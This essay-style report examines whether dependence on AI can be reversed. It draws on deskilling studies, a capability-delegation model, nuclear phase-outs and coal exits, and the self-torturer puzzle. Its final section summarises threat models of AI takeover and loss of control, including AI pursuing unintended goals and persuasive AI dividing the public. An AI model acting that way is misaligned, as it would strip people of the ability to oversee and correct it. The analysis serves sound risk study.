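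Of the studies here, this trial comes closest to measuring recovery, but Pedersen and colleagues did not test the doctors' unaided work during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether they had lost any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. Those doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden some deskilling. The trial should reassure a health service that has used AI for a few months, but it is much weaker evidence about one that has used AI for ten years.

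### Students, programmers and pilots

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the control group in practice, but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. Students with a tutoring version that gave hints and held back the answers improved even more in practice, and this version largely removed the harm in the exam.

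These students were learning new material, so the 17 per cent mostly reflects learning they missed. The same is true of a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a test taken without it and did not finish the task significantly faster. A profession could lose a skill without any member forgetting it, if older members retired and younger ones had never learned it.

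Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments testing 1,222 Americans on things they could already do. In the best controlled experiment, everyone first had to show that they could solve a simple fraction problem. One group then did 11 more problems with help from GPT-5, and the other did the same problems alone. When the researchers removed the AI without warning, its users solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, while the other group solved 77 per cent. The gap was wider in a reading experiment, at 76 against 89 per cent, and the AI users skipped 8 per cent of questions, compared with 1 per cent in the control group.

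People do not forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The control group had had more practice, and the AI users may have lost motivation because they were paid the same whatever they answered. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

Other experiments found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI to diagnose a problem then answered questions about it unaided, and less educated participants did slightly better than those who had worked without AI. In a board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), help from AI raised scores while it lasted but made no reliable difference afterwards. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI's help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42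 a minute, against 3.86 for those who did not, but those who chose to ask may have been weaker to begin with. A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), concludes that the outcome tends to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. No experiment has yet settled this by controlling who does the thinking.

Airline pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and noticing that an instrument had failed. The researchers had no record of how well the pilots had done these things years earlier, and they did not retrain the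 pilots to see how quickly they improved.

The evidence that AI makes experienced professionals worse at their jobs is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. None of these studies tested whether people can relearn skills after years of dependence on AI.

### A model of capability and delegation

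Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to answer it with a mathematical model. *H* is people's capability at a task, from 0 to 1. *D* is delegation, the share of the task that they hand to AI. *K* is the AI's capability, which stays fixed. The two equations give the rates at which *H* and *D* change:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

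In the capability equation, people learn only from the work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*, at a rate that depends on α. They forget at a rate that depends on β and on how much they delegate. In the delegation equation, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The δ term adds the influence of seeing other people delegate.

When *K* is below 1, the model has two stable states. In one, people have full capability and delegate nothing. They are better than the AI, so they keep doing the work, which keeps them good at it. In the other, they delegate everything and have no capability left. A society's starting point determines which state it reaches.

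People relearn slowly from a low level because they need some skill to build on, which is why *H* also appears in the learning term. With Park and colleagues' standard settings (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01), a society that gives up AI completely at *H* = 0.5 regains about 0.013 of capability per period. At *H* = 0 it regains 0.0005, about one twenty-fifth as much. The ε term represents learning from outside sources such as books and courses. If ε were zero, a society that had lost the skill entirely could never get it back.

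Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their own equation does not support this. If a period is a month and β is 0.03, their standard value, ten years of complete delegation reduces capability to about 3 per cent. If people then do all the work themselves, capability returns to 50 per cent in about five and a half years and to 90 per cent in nine. The paper also gives 2,000 periods as the time needed to rise from zero to 50 per cent, but solving the equation gives 92.

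In this model, the dependent state is hard to leave because the AI is still available. Suppose that after those ten years a government persuades people to delegate only 5 per cent of the work but leaves an AI with *K* = 0.9 on the market. The AI is far better at the work than they are, so within seven months they are delegating more than half of it again. The government would have to keep the AI off the market for years, during which people would do the work badly.

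The paper's best-known claim is that capability collapses when *K* passes about 0.85. In the equations, the skilled state remains stable until *K* reaches 1. The lower threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people, some of whom become dependent early by chance. Average capability in the simulation stays above 0.8 as long as *K* is below 0.8, but it is 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.9.

Park and colleagues then make their simulated people do some of their tasks without AI, with *K* at 0.9:

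| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Capability that remains (1 = full) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

One paper says that a 20 per cent rule would "preserve the majority of human capability". The rule preserves 92 per cent more capability than no rule, but still less than a third of full capability. In the paper's simulation, people keep more than half only if they do two tasks in five themselves.

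### How well the evidence fits the model

Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate β using one result from each of four fields, including the Polish colonoscopies, Bastani's students and Casner and Schooler's pilots. Any model with one adjustable number can match one result, so these matches do not test the model, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the inputs are also doubtful. They count the 17 per cent gap between Bastani's students and their control group as forgetting, although the students had not learned the material in the first place. They also treat the pilots' 38 per cent failure rate on some tasks as a 38 per cent loss of capability.

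The Polish figures imply a loss of about 2 per cent a week. At that rate, doctors would keep only about a third of their ability to find adenomas after a year. The Norwegian doctors, who used AI for months, showed no loss close to that size afterwards.

A larger test uses the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. Scores fell more where internet use was higher, and the model fits the scores with only three adjustable numbers. But pupils sat the 2022 tests before ChatGPT came out, so internet use is a proxy for delegation to AI. Park and colleagues accept that the pandemic, curriculum changes and demographic shifts may also have lowered scores, and that their data cannot establish the cause.

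They measure *K* by dividing an AI model's score on tests such as medical licensing exams by an expert's score. This puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, already past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. By late 2026 the best models had matched or passed experts on such tests, which would put *K* at 1 and leave complete dependence as the only stable state. Yet people still do much of the work these exams are supposed to represent. *K* is supposed to capture how much of a job AI can take over, and exam scores are a poor guide to that.

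Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. Their model is still useful because it shows what researchers would need to measure, most importantly how fast people regain capability after they stop delegating.

### When the recovery point lies below the tipping point

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investment managers who can rely on AI or on their own judgement. A manager who acts differently from her peers and then performs badly may lose her job, and this pressure to conform leads managers to use AI. Past a certain level of pressure, the market tips and nearly every manager uses AI.

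While a manager relies on AI, her own judgement gets worse. In each period the variance of her errors grows by a factor of 1 + κ*d*, where *d* is her reliance on AI and κ is the speed at which skill decays. If κ is 5 per cent and she relies on AI completely, the variance is 63 per cent higher after ten periods.

Suppose a market tips from human judgement to AI when the pressure reaches 10 on some scale. If managers had kept their skills, reducing the pressure to just below 10 would bring human judgement back. But after years of using AI, managers would do worse on their own than they used to, so the pressure might have to fall to 6 before they would risk going back. This gap, called hysteresis, widens the longer managers depend on AI and the faster their skills decay. Meng and Chen prove that models of this type have a gap only if something that makes the alternative to AI worse builds up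 over time. That could be the loss of an organisation's knowledge as well as the loss of individual skill.

They use 99.5 million reported holdings of American investment managers to test a different part of the model, and show that portfolios have become more alike since 2016. This is relevant to whether managers are herding, but it doesn't measure their skills. Nobody has yet tested their prediction that managers would be slower to stop using AI than they were to adopt it.

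Lost skill also adds to the hysteresis that comes from sunk investment. In the previous section's hospital example, ten years without practice might raise the cost of recruiting and training radiologists from £4 a scan to £7. The AI would then have to cost more than £13 a scan to run, rather than £10, before switching back to radiologists saved money.

### Practice, drills and training

The most direct remedy is to make people keep doing some of the work. In safety alerts in 2013 and 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. Casner and Schooler's results suggest that handling the aircraft is the skill that least needs this practice, so perhaps pilots should also switch off the map from time to time.

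A rule that health service radiologists must read a fifth of all scans without AI would be fairly cheap. At the hospital's prices of £6 for a radiologist and £2 for running the AI, it would cost an extra £800,000 a year for every million scans. Harm to patients might be the bigger problem. If the AI misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, a fifth of patients would get worse care so that doctors could stay in practice. The service could avoid this by having radiologists record their own readings before they see the AI's. Radiologists would get the practice, patients would get both opinions, and the service would have a continuous record of how well its doctors do without AI.

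Some evidence supports arrangements that make people think before AI gives them the answer, and the best of it comes from Bastani's tutor. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, AI users who asked mainly for hints solved 76 per cent of the final problems, nearly the same as the control group, while those who asked for answers solved 65 per cent. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

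Drills, in which an organisation switches the AI off for a day or a week, can also expose problems that individual practice would miss, such as referral forms that no longer work without it. The evidence that drills preserve skill comes mostly from simulation. In Park and colleagues' simulation, simulated people kept 0.35 of their capability when the AI failed at random a quarter of the time, against 0.13 when it never failed. Real drills would also produce the repeated measurements of unaided work that research now lacks. Park and colleagues suggest watching such measurements for early signs of a collapse.

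To recover a lost skill, an organisation depends on someone still teaching it. In Park and colleagues' model, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 78 periods to 28. They take this as a reason to protect training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in 1998 because satellites and computers did the job better. It resumed in 2015 out of concern that an enemy might hack or jam the satellite system. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, because its graduates needed it for their licensing exam, so the country still had instructors and a syllabus. The Naval Academy's new teaching took only a few hours, whereas the old course had been one of its most demanding, but the Navy only needed officers to have a backup. A health service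 would have a harder task, because a radiologist who has learned only the basics cannot safely take over from an AI system.

### Work that people have never done unaided

Sailors had used the stars for centuries, so the Navy had an earlier method to return to. Some tasks have no such method. The B-2 bomber is so unstable in the air that no pilot could fly it without computers, however much they practiced, so there is no human skill to restore. The Air Force can still preserve its ability to stop or choose another path by grounding the aircraft, using a different one, or installing several flight computers in case one fails.

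Park and colleagues' model does not cover tasks that people could never do, because *H* = 1 is the most that people can do unaided. Their results on practice therefore apply only to work that people once did well. When AI does a task that people never could, they may still be able to check the result. If an AI system finds a tumour too faint for any radiologist to see, a biopsy can confirm it. A hospital that could still do biopsies could find out that its AI had started raising false alarms, but it could not find the faint tumours itself.

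The health service would find it harder to go back to human readers as the AI improved, even if its radiologists lost no skill. Suppose the radiologists always find 80 of every 100 tumours, while the AI finds 85 in its first year and 97 in its tenth. Going back would mean missing 5 more tumours in every 100 in the first year and 17 more in the tenth.

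## What do nuclear phase-outs and energy transitions show about reversal?

No country has depended on AI for years and then given it up, so a government that wants to withdraw an AI system has no close precedent. Several countries have given up nuclear power, and some later wanted it back. Their experience offers evidence about how a society stops using a technology that meets a large part of its needs, and how hard it is to recover that technology afterward.

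### Germany's exit

Germany decided twice to phase out nuclear power. In 2000 Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a phase-out with the plant operators, and in 2002 parliament banned new reactors and limited the lifetimes of existing ones. Angela Merkel's government extended those lifetimes in 2010, but she abandoned the extension after the Fukushima accident in Japan a few months later. By August 2011 eight of Germany's 17 reactors had closed for good, and the law set a closing date for each of the others, the last at the end of 2022.

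After Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, the German government let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023 (IWR Online, 2026) but did not order fresh fuel for them. Nuclear plants had supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity before Fukushima, but only about 5 per cent by the end. Over the 23 years since the first agreement, renewables had grown from about 6 per cent of consumption to about half.

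The electricity companies argued that the state had taken their property. The Federal Constitutional Court partly agreed in 2016, and in 2021 the government settled with the four operators for about €2.4 billion. The operators had meanwhile paid about €24 billion into a public fund. In return, the state took over storing and burying the waste, along with the risk that the costs will exceed the fund. The operators still pay for dismantling the plants.

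The greatest harm may have fallen on people who had no part in these negotiations. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of this came from deaths due to air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). In the 2022 journal version, Jarvis and colleagues lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

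They add that officials would have to overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident considerably to think the phase-out worthwhile. Suppose an accident would cost €500 billion. To justify even the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost, €3 billion a year, closing the reactors must have removed a yearly risk of 0.6 per cent, or one accident in about 170 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 15,000 years, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, 17 reactors would have one in about 440 years. But someone who put the cost of an accident at €1.5 trillion would find the phase-out just worth that lowest estimate.

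Opponents of nuclear power reply that Germany managed well without it. BUND Naturschutz, a Bavarian environmental group, points out that in the first year after the last closures, electricity from fossil fuels fell from 208.6 to 154.4 terawatt-hours and prices fell too. But the previous year included the worst of the gas crisis, and the group attributes 22.4 terawatt-hours of the drop to lower consumption and lost exports. The comparison doesn't show how much further fossil generation would have fallen if the three reactors had kept running. A better reply would be that the promise to leave nuclear power helped win support for wind and solar. If so, some of their growth counts as a benefit of the phase-out, but it is hard to establish how much.

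### Can Germany go back?

In January 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's nuclear phase-out a "major strategic mistake" (Zimová, 2026, *German chancellor*). Two months later he said, "The decision is irreversible", and added that he regretted it (Brussels Signal, 2026, *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*).

In June several former plant managers wrote a letter saying that Germany's recently closed reactors could run again. According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), they relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association. The report concludes that up to 14 reactors could return if dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. Germany's nuclear technology association says at most six could, according to World Nuclear News.

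A Bundestag paper cites an estimate by Radiant that 12 gigawatts of nuclear capacity could return to service for about €19 billion if dismantling stopped immediately. That is about €1,600 per kilowatt, compared with roughly €8,000 for France's newest reactor, at Flamanville. The estimate comes from advocates, but even if the true cost were twice as high, repairing a partly dismantled plant would be much cheaper than building a new one.

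This case weakens as dismantling continues. Germany's environment ministry (BMUV) says workers have already removed all four main coolant pumps from Isar 2, one of the last three reactors to close. The head of EnBW, which owned another of the three, said reversing the work would take many years and enormous investment, according to Clean Energy Wire. E.ON, the owner of Isar 2, called a restart "primarily a political question".

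Restarting the plants also faces a legal obstacle. In an opinion published by an anti-nuclear campaign, Renneberg (2025) points out that the last three plants lost their right to operate on 16 April 2023 and that running one now would be a crime. He argues that parliament could not simply restore the right, because an operator would have to apply for it again. The former managers admit that the operators have no interest in applying under current rules.

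Merz's "irreversible" is therefore a judgement about cost and politics, and German law is helping to make it true by requiring operators to start dismantling a plant as soon as it closes. This means that people who know the plant are still there to take it apart, and no later government is left with a derelict site. But it also meant that Germany was destroying its option to return to nuclear power while its leaders were coming to regret the decision to leave. If the law had let the owners mothball the last three reactors for five years, someone would have had to pay for staff and maintenance, but the country could have waited to see how the energy crisis turned out.

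Germany has kept some of its nuclear skills. A factory in Lingen is preparing to make fuel for Soviet-designed reactors in five other countries, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German company prepares production of nuclear fuels for Soviet-designed power plants* (2026). The former managers also point to reactors of German or similar design in Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina, whose staff and suppliers still know the technology.

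### Countries that changed their minds

Japan also stopped its reactors after Fukushima, and for almost two years from September 2013 none was running. But unlike in Germany, utilities scrapped only 21 of the 54, including all six at Fukushima Daiichi, and kept the rest maintained and staffed while they sought approval under stricter safety rules. The first reactor to meet those rules restarted in 2015. The fifteenth, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, started up in January 2026 after almost 14 years idle, and many of its operators had never run a working reactor. Preserving the option to restart was expensive, because Japan had to maintain idle plants while importing coal and gas to replace them.

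Belgium's parliament repealed the country's nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, but changing the law was not enough to keep all the remaining reactors open. Two more closed later that year because the operator, Engie, did not want to keep running them.

Holtec bought the Palisades plant in Michigan to dismantle it after it closed in 2022, then decided to restart it. Inspectors found damaged tubes in its steam generators. The previous owner had not expected the plant to run again and had skipped a standard treatment that protects the tubes during a long shutdown.

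| Country | Decision to leave | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2003 law | Five of seven reactors had closed by the end of 2025; the other two may run until 2035 |
| Italy | 1987 referendum | All plants closed; in 2025 the government adopted an enabling law for new reactors, with uncertain prospects |
| Japan | Government plan in 2012, dropped by the next government | 15 reactors had restarted by January 2026 |
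| Spain | 2019 plan to close all plants by 2035 | Parties that favour nuclear power won the November 2026 election |
| Sweden | 1980 referendum | Six of 12 reactors closed; parliament allowed replacements in 2010 and approved state aid for new reactors in 2025 |
| Taiwan | Government policy from 2016 | The last reactor closed in May 2025; most voters in an August referendum backed a return, but too few took part for it to pass |
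| United States | Owners closed individual plants, mostly because of cost | The regulator cleared Palisades to return to operation in August 2025; owners plan to restart two other reactors |

Spain's phase-out may be the easiest of these to reverse, because its reactors are still running and supply about a fifth of its electricity. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) cautions that energy did not decide the election.

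Apart from Italy, these countries mostly changed course while they still had reactors that were running or could be restarted. Italy closed its plants a generation ago and would have to start almost from the beginning.

### Which conditions make stopping possible?

Bergen, whose two conditions for a reversible technology appeared earlier, compared the nuclear programmes of India, France and the United States. In India, a single government department controlled civil and military research and kept much of the work secret. Critics had little information and few ways to use it. The three-phase plan that the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed in 1954 still guides the programme.

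American utilities, by contrast, were mostly private companies that had to cover their costs, and opponents could challenge them in court. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress then split these roles, and stricter regulation raised costs. New reactor orders stopped around the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but existing reactors kept running and producing waste.

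France switched reactor designs within its nuclear programme. The atomic energy commission wanted a French gas-cooled reactor that also made plutonium for weapons, while the state electricity company, EDF, wanted cheap power. By the end of the 1960s, EDF had won the argument for an American design. Bergen concludes that people can stop or redirect a technology when its parts conflict, as safety and low cost did in the United States, and when those who see the conflict have enough information and power to act on it.

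Dei, Locatelli and colleagues compared Germany, Italy, France and Britain in *Same events, different trajectories*, using 266 documents and two expert workshops. They argue that a shock such as Chernobyl or Fukushima does not by itself decide what a country does. In France, a centralised state owned the main companies and kept its critics at a distance, so the nuclear programme survived both accidents. In Germany, there had been an anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and parliament had legislated for a phase-out before Fukushima.

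The comparison identifies 21 factors but covers only four countries, too few to show which factors mattered. Dei and colleagues attribute the German and Italian exits partly to direct democracy. Italians did vote on nuclear power in 1987 and 2011, but the explanation looks doubtful for Germany, which held no national referendum and whose parliament passed both phase-out laws.

They treat a programme's ability to withstand shocks as a strength that governments might want to build up, whereas Bergen treats much the same property as irreversibility. Both have a point about France. The secrecy that protected its reactors from public pressure would also have protected a bad technology, but the reactors gave the country some of the cleanest electricity in Europe, so a choice that is hard to reverse may still be a good one.

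### Britain's exit from coal

Coal generated about 39 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012, 22 per cent in 2015, 9 per cent in 2016 and 1 per cent in 2023. In November 2015 the government announced it would end coal power by 2025, and it later brought the deadline forward by a year. The last plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024, 142 years after the country's first coal plant opened in London.

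Most of the fall in coal generation came long before the deadline. Britain already had gas plants with spare capacity, and from 2013 a carbon tax made coal less competitive. Gas rose from 28 per cent of generation in 2012 to 42 per cent in 2016. Wind and solar rose from about 6 per cent in 2012 to about a third by 2023. Consumers didn't need new appliances or skills to use the electricity, and the companies that lost coal plants could often earn money from other kinds of generation. Mining communities had already suffered much of the harm when the pits closed in the 1980s and 1990s.

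Britain also temporarily kept the option of returning to coal. During the gas crisis in the winter of 2022–23, the government had several old coal units kept on standby at a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. The grid operator hardly used them, but the spending was still reasonable if a cold, windless week without enough gas would have caused blackouts.

Britain stopped generating electricity from coal and redirected its electricity system to other sources, but it could not undo the effects of 142 years of coal power. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted in that time will stay in the air for centuries.

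### Keeping a waste repository open

French law goes unusually far in requiring that later generations be able to change their minds about nuclear waste. Since 2006 it has required any deep repository for the most dangerous waste to be reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The waste agency, Andra, must keep its designs adaptable and be able to recover buried waste for a period consistent with the plans for operating and closing the site. Reviews must take place at least every five years, and only parliament can authorise final closure. In 2023 Andra applied to build the repository, Cigéo, about 500 metres down in clay in eastern France.

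One objection is that an open repository is riskier than a sealed one. People have to ventilate the tunnels, keep water out and guard the waste, and a war or a financial crisis could stop them before they seal the site. Engineers chose deep burial largely because a sealed site should stay safe without maintenance. Keeping a repository open gives later generations a choice, but it also gives them the work and danger of managing waste they did not produce.

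Bergen discusses the opposite complaint, made by Yannick Barthe, that such plans give up reversibility too soon. Two common reasons for keeping waste recoverable are that someone may find a way to make it harmless and that the repository may perform worse than expected. Both are more likely to matter in the distant future, but recovery becomes harder as workers fill the tunnels, and in practice it ends when they seal the site. Since the waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, a century of reversibility mainly allows people to correct mistakes in construction and early operation. That may be worth the extra burden, but it doesn't give all later generations the right to choose again.

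Bergen also shows that a country can become committed to a technology before anyone has built it at full scale. American scientists recommended deep burial for nuclear waste in 1957. Officials considered alternatives in the 1970s, such as the seabed, polar ice and outer space, but funding, expertise and regulations were already focused on burial. A 1982 law made burial national policy, and in 1987 Congress limited the search for a site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration abandoned that site, but deep burial remained official policy. Governments could commit themselves to an AI system in a similar way, by writing standards and training staff around it before it had treated a patient or decided a case.

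### What carries over to AI

In an analogy with AI, a reactor can stand for the AI system that a society wants to stop using, or for whatever AI replaces. On the second analogy, a health service's radiologists resemble Germany's last reactors, since both are expensive to keep and hard to restore after a few years of neglect. Germany's rule of immediate dismantling is like closing the radiology schools in the year the AI arrives, and Japan's idle reactors are like radiologists who stay on the payroll and keep practising.

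Substitutes matter as much for AI as for energy, but they are harder to find. Electricity from gas does the same job as electricity from coal. A hospital that stops using AI needs people who can do the work, and training new staff may take a decade or more. Germany's experience also shows that a substitute may be worse. If tired, badly trained doctors replaced the AI, patients could die, as people in Germany died from pollution when coal replaced nuclear power.

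Britain took almost nine years from announcing the end of coal power to closing its last coal plant, and Germany took 23 years from its first agreement to phase out nuclear power to closing its last reactor. This gave both countries time to build alternatives. AI can spread through a profession much faster than that, so a planned withdrawal might take longer than adoption did. The health service could announce today that AI will read fewer scans each year as new radiologists qualify, but an emergency withdrawal after the discovery of a dangerous fault would not leave time to train them.

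Germany's government had to deal with four companies and 17 reactors at known sites. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a government could negotiate with them in a similar way, at least over models that run on the companies' own servers. But AI has many more users, and each hospital or bank that has reorganised its work around AI would have to figure out for itself how to undo the change. Nobody has a complete list of who runs models with open weights.

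Nuclear power depends on physical plants, which make it slow to stop but easy to monitor, because inspectors can see whether a reactor is running. Data centres are physical too, so governments could monitor large training runs to some extent, but a finished model can run on much less equipment.

A ban on AI would be easier to lift than a nuclear phase-out because models are easy to copy. A company that had to withdraw a model could store the weights at almost no cost and restore the service within days if the ban proved a mistake. Germany would need years and billions of euros to bring back its reactors. This weakens the argument that stopping AI is as irreversible as continuing with it, although a country that stopped alone could still fall behind its rivals. A health service could switch its AI back on in a week, but replacing radiologists it had lost could take longer than Japan took to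 restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

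## How would anyone know that a point of no return is near?

Most of the countries that went back to nuclear power did so while some of their reactors could still run, and anyone could count those reactors. A health service that hands its scans to AI a few at a time has no such clear sign. If it gives AI one more scan in every thousand each week, patients notice nothing, the service saves a little money, and no week stands out as the one when it should have stopped.

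### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may try every setting, but he must then return to the one he was at and decide whether to go up by one. Each step up earns him $10,000, but he may never go back down.

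He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on, because each step brings money and no extra pain he can feel. If he acts on that preference every week for about 19 years, he will have $10 million and be in agony, and he would gladly give up all the money to be back at 0. He could learn how bad the highest setting is by trying it in the first week, so the problem is not ignorance. His preferences run in a circle, and he could not find out by experiment which setting is the first that is worse than 0.

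Communities can fall into the same trap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes an argument by Chrisoula Andreou that a community could slowly poison itself even if its members agreed about everything. Another month of making luxuries that pollute the air does not noticeably harm anyone's health, but decades of it do.

Unlike Quinn's man, a health service can still turn the dial back for some years, though doing so gets harder over time. But he can feel what setting 1,000 is like before he starts, while nobody can spend a week in a health service that has depended on AI for 20 years.

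Some philosophers think there is no puzzle. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2016) considers a version in which each step brings a short burst of pleasure and a tiny increase in lifelong pain. If 1,000 steps do far more harm than good, and all the steps are equally good and equally harmful, then each step does more harm than good. The man should never touch the dial, and his mistake is to treat an increase he cannot feel as harmless. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued similarly that the increases would show up in enough trials. The man might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time.

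Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that this doesn't help when each step carries a small, independent chance of disaster. If every cigarette has the same tiny chance of starting a cancer, the smoker faces the same trade-off each time. On the standard theory, a smoker whose preferences never change should smoke either all of them or none, although smoking a few and stopping seems sensible.

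### Setting a limit in advance

Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. Michael Bratman argues for keeping to it because a rational planner considers how she will see her plan when it is over, and someone who revises her plan whenever one more step looks attractive will end up regretting it. The planner therefore compares stopping at 200 with ending at 1,000, instead of comparing only 200 with 201 as the man does on his own.

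If it is reasonable to stop at 200, it is also reasonable to stop at 201. *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading, 2026) notes that people may have good reasons for choosing roughly some number, but that these reasons are often too vague to rule out a small increase. Suppose the health service requires radiologists to read 20 per cent of all scans without AI. A minister who needs to save money can ask why it should not be 19 per cent, since no study will find a difference, and her successor can ask the same about 18.

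This objection is weaker than it looks. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is useful even though driving at 31 is hardly more dangerous. An arbitrary limit mainly needs something that makes it hard to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a worker who signs up for pension contributions that she can stop only with a month's notice, and who loses money if she withdraws her savings early. A legislature could similarly require a public vote before anyone lowered the 20 per cent.

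Tenenbaum and Raffman think that a sensible person may not need an exact limit. One more second online makes no real difference to someone taking a break from writing a memo, and she only has to stop at one of the thousands of points that would leave her enough time to finish. This seems right if she remembers how long she has been online. But Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who at each setting thinks that an accident caused his pain and that nobody will make him another offer. He acts reasonably every time and still ends up in agony. A health service whose ministers change every two or three years is in a similar position unless each minister inherits a record of how much work people did before the first scan went to the AI.

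### Many small decisions by many people

Quinn's man makes all the decisions himself, but in 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described what happens when they are spread among many people, which he called the tyranny of small decisions. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could and relied on the train when they couldn't. It did not earn enough to cover its costs and closed in May 1959. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reports that the commuters were dismayed. Their choices about how to make each trip had led to the closure, though none of them had ever decided whether Ithaca should have a railway.

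To test whether the closure was a mistake, Kahn suggested that each resident ask herself how much she would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train running. Suppose the line cost $400,000 a year, and 20,000 people each spent $10 a year on tickets but would have pledged $25. Ticket sales of $200,000 would not cover the cost, but pledges of $500,000 would have. The residents lost a service worth more to them than it cost, for much the same reason that the owner of Weisbrod's park could not charge people who never visited.

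*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) describes the same pattern in the loss of almost half the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970. Hundreds of owners converted hundreds of small tracts. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes if asked. He was pessimistic about the obvious remedy of having a higher authority decide the whole question, because agencies get tangled in their own procedures and leave the decisions to lower levels by default, and politicians find it much easier to rule on one piece of land than on a coastline.

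Hospitals could lose radiology this way. Each one would let a few radiologists go, assuming it could always hire from the others, and the profession would disappear without any minister deciding to end it.

### A point of no return before any visible loss

A point of no return is the moment after which reversing course would require sacrifices that no one could or would make. Daniel Kokotajlo uses the term more narrowly in his 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, to mean the day when the people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argues that they should plan around this date, which may come years before any AI holds political power.

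He gives three ways this could happen. A laboratory might have a dangerous AI safely contained while rivals are about to build and release their own, with no time to persuade them not to. Weaker AI systems might become so profitable that political opposition makes it impossible to slow them down or keep them out of powerful positions. Or AI that is good at little except persuasion might leave the public and governments too divided to take any warning seriously. Then people might have excellent evidence that the point was near and still be unable to agree on what it meant.

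Kokotajlo's definition depends on who is trying to change things. A small group of researchers could be past the point of no return while a government still had the power and the will to intervene. He also accepts that influence may decline over several years, or may have begun declining long ago, so any single date would be an approximation.

Stix and colleagues describe a condition that could come earlier still, a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems already have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. A system might pursue goals nobody intended, or simply malfunction. They expect society to reach this state unless it strategically manages the pressure to give AI more important work, and they say that governments would then have to contain the danger indefinitely. A society in this state may still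 be able to take the permissions back, but nothing in daily life would show how much depended on doing so.

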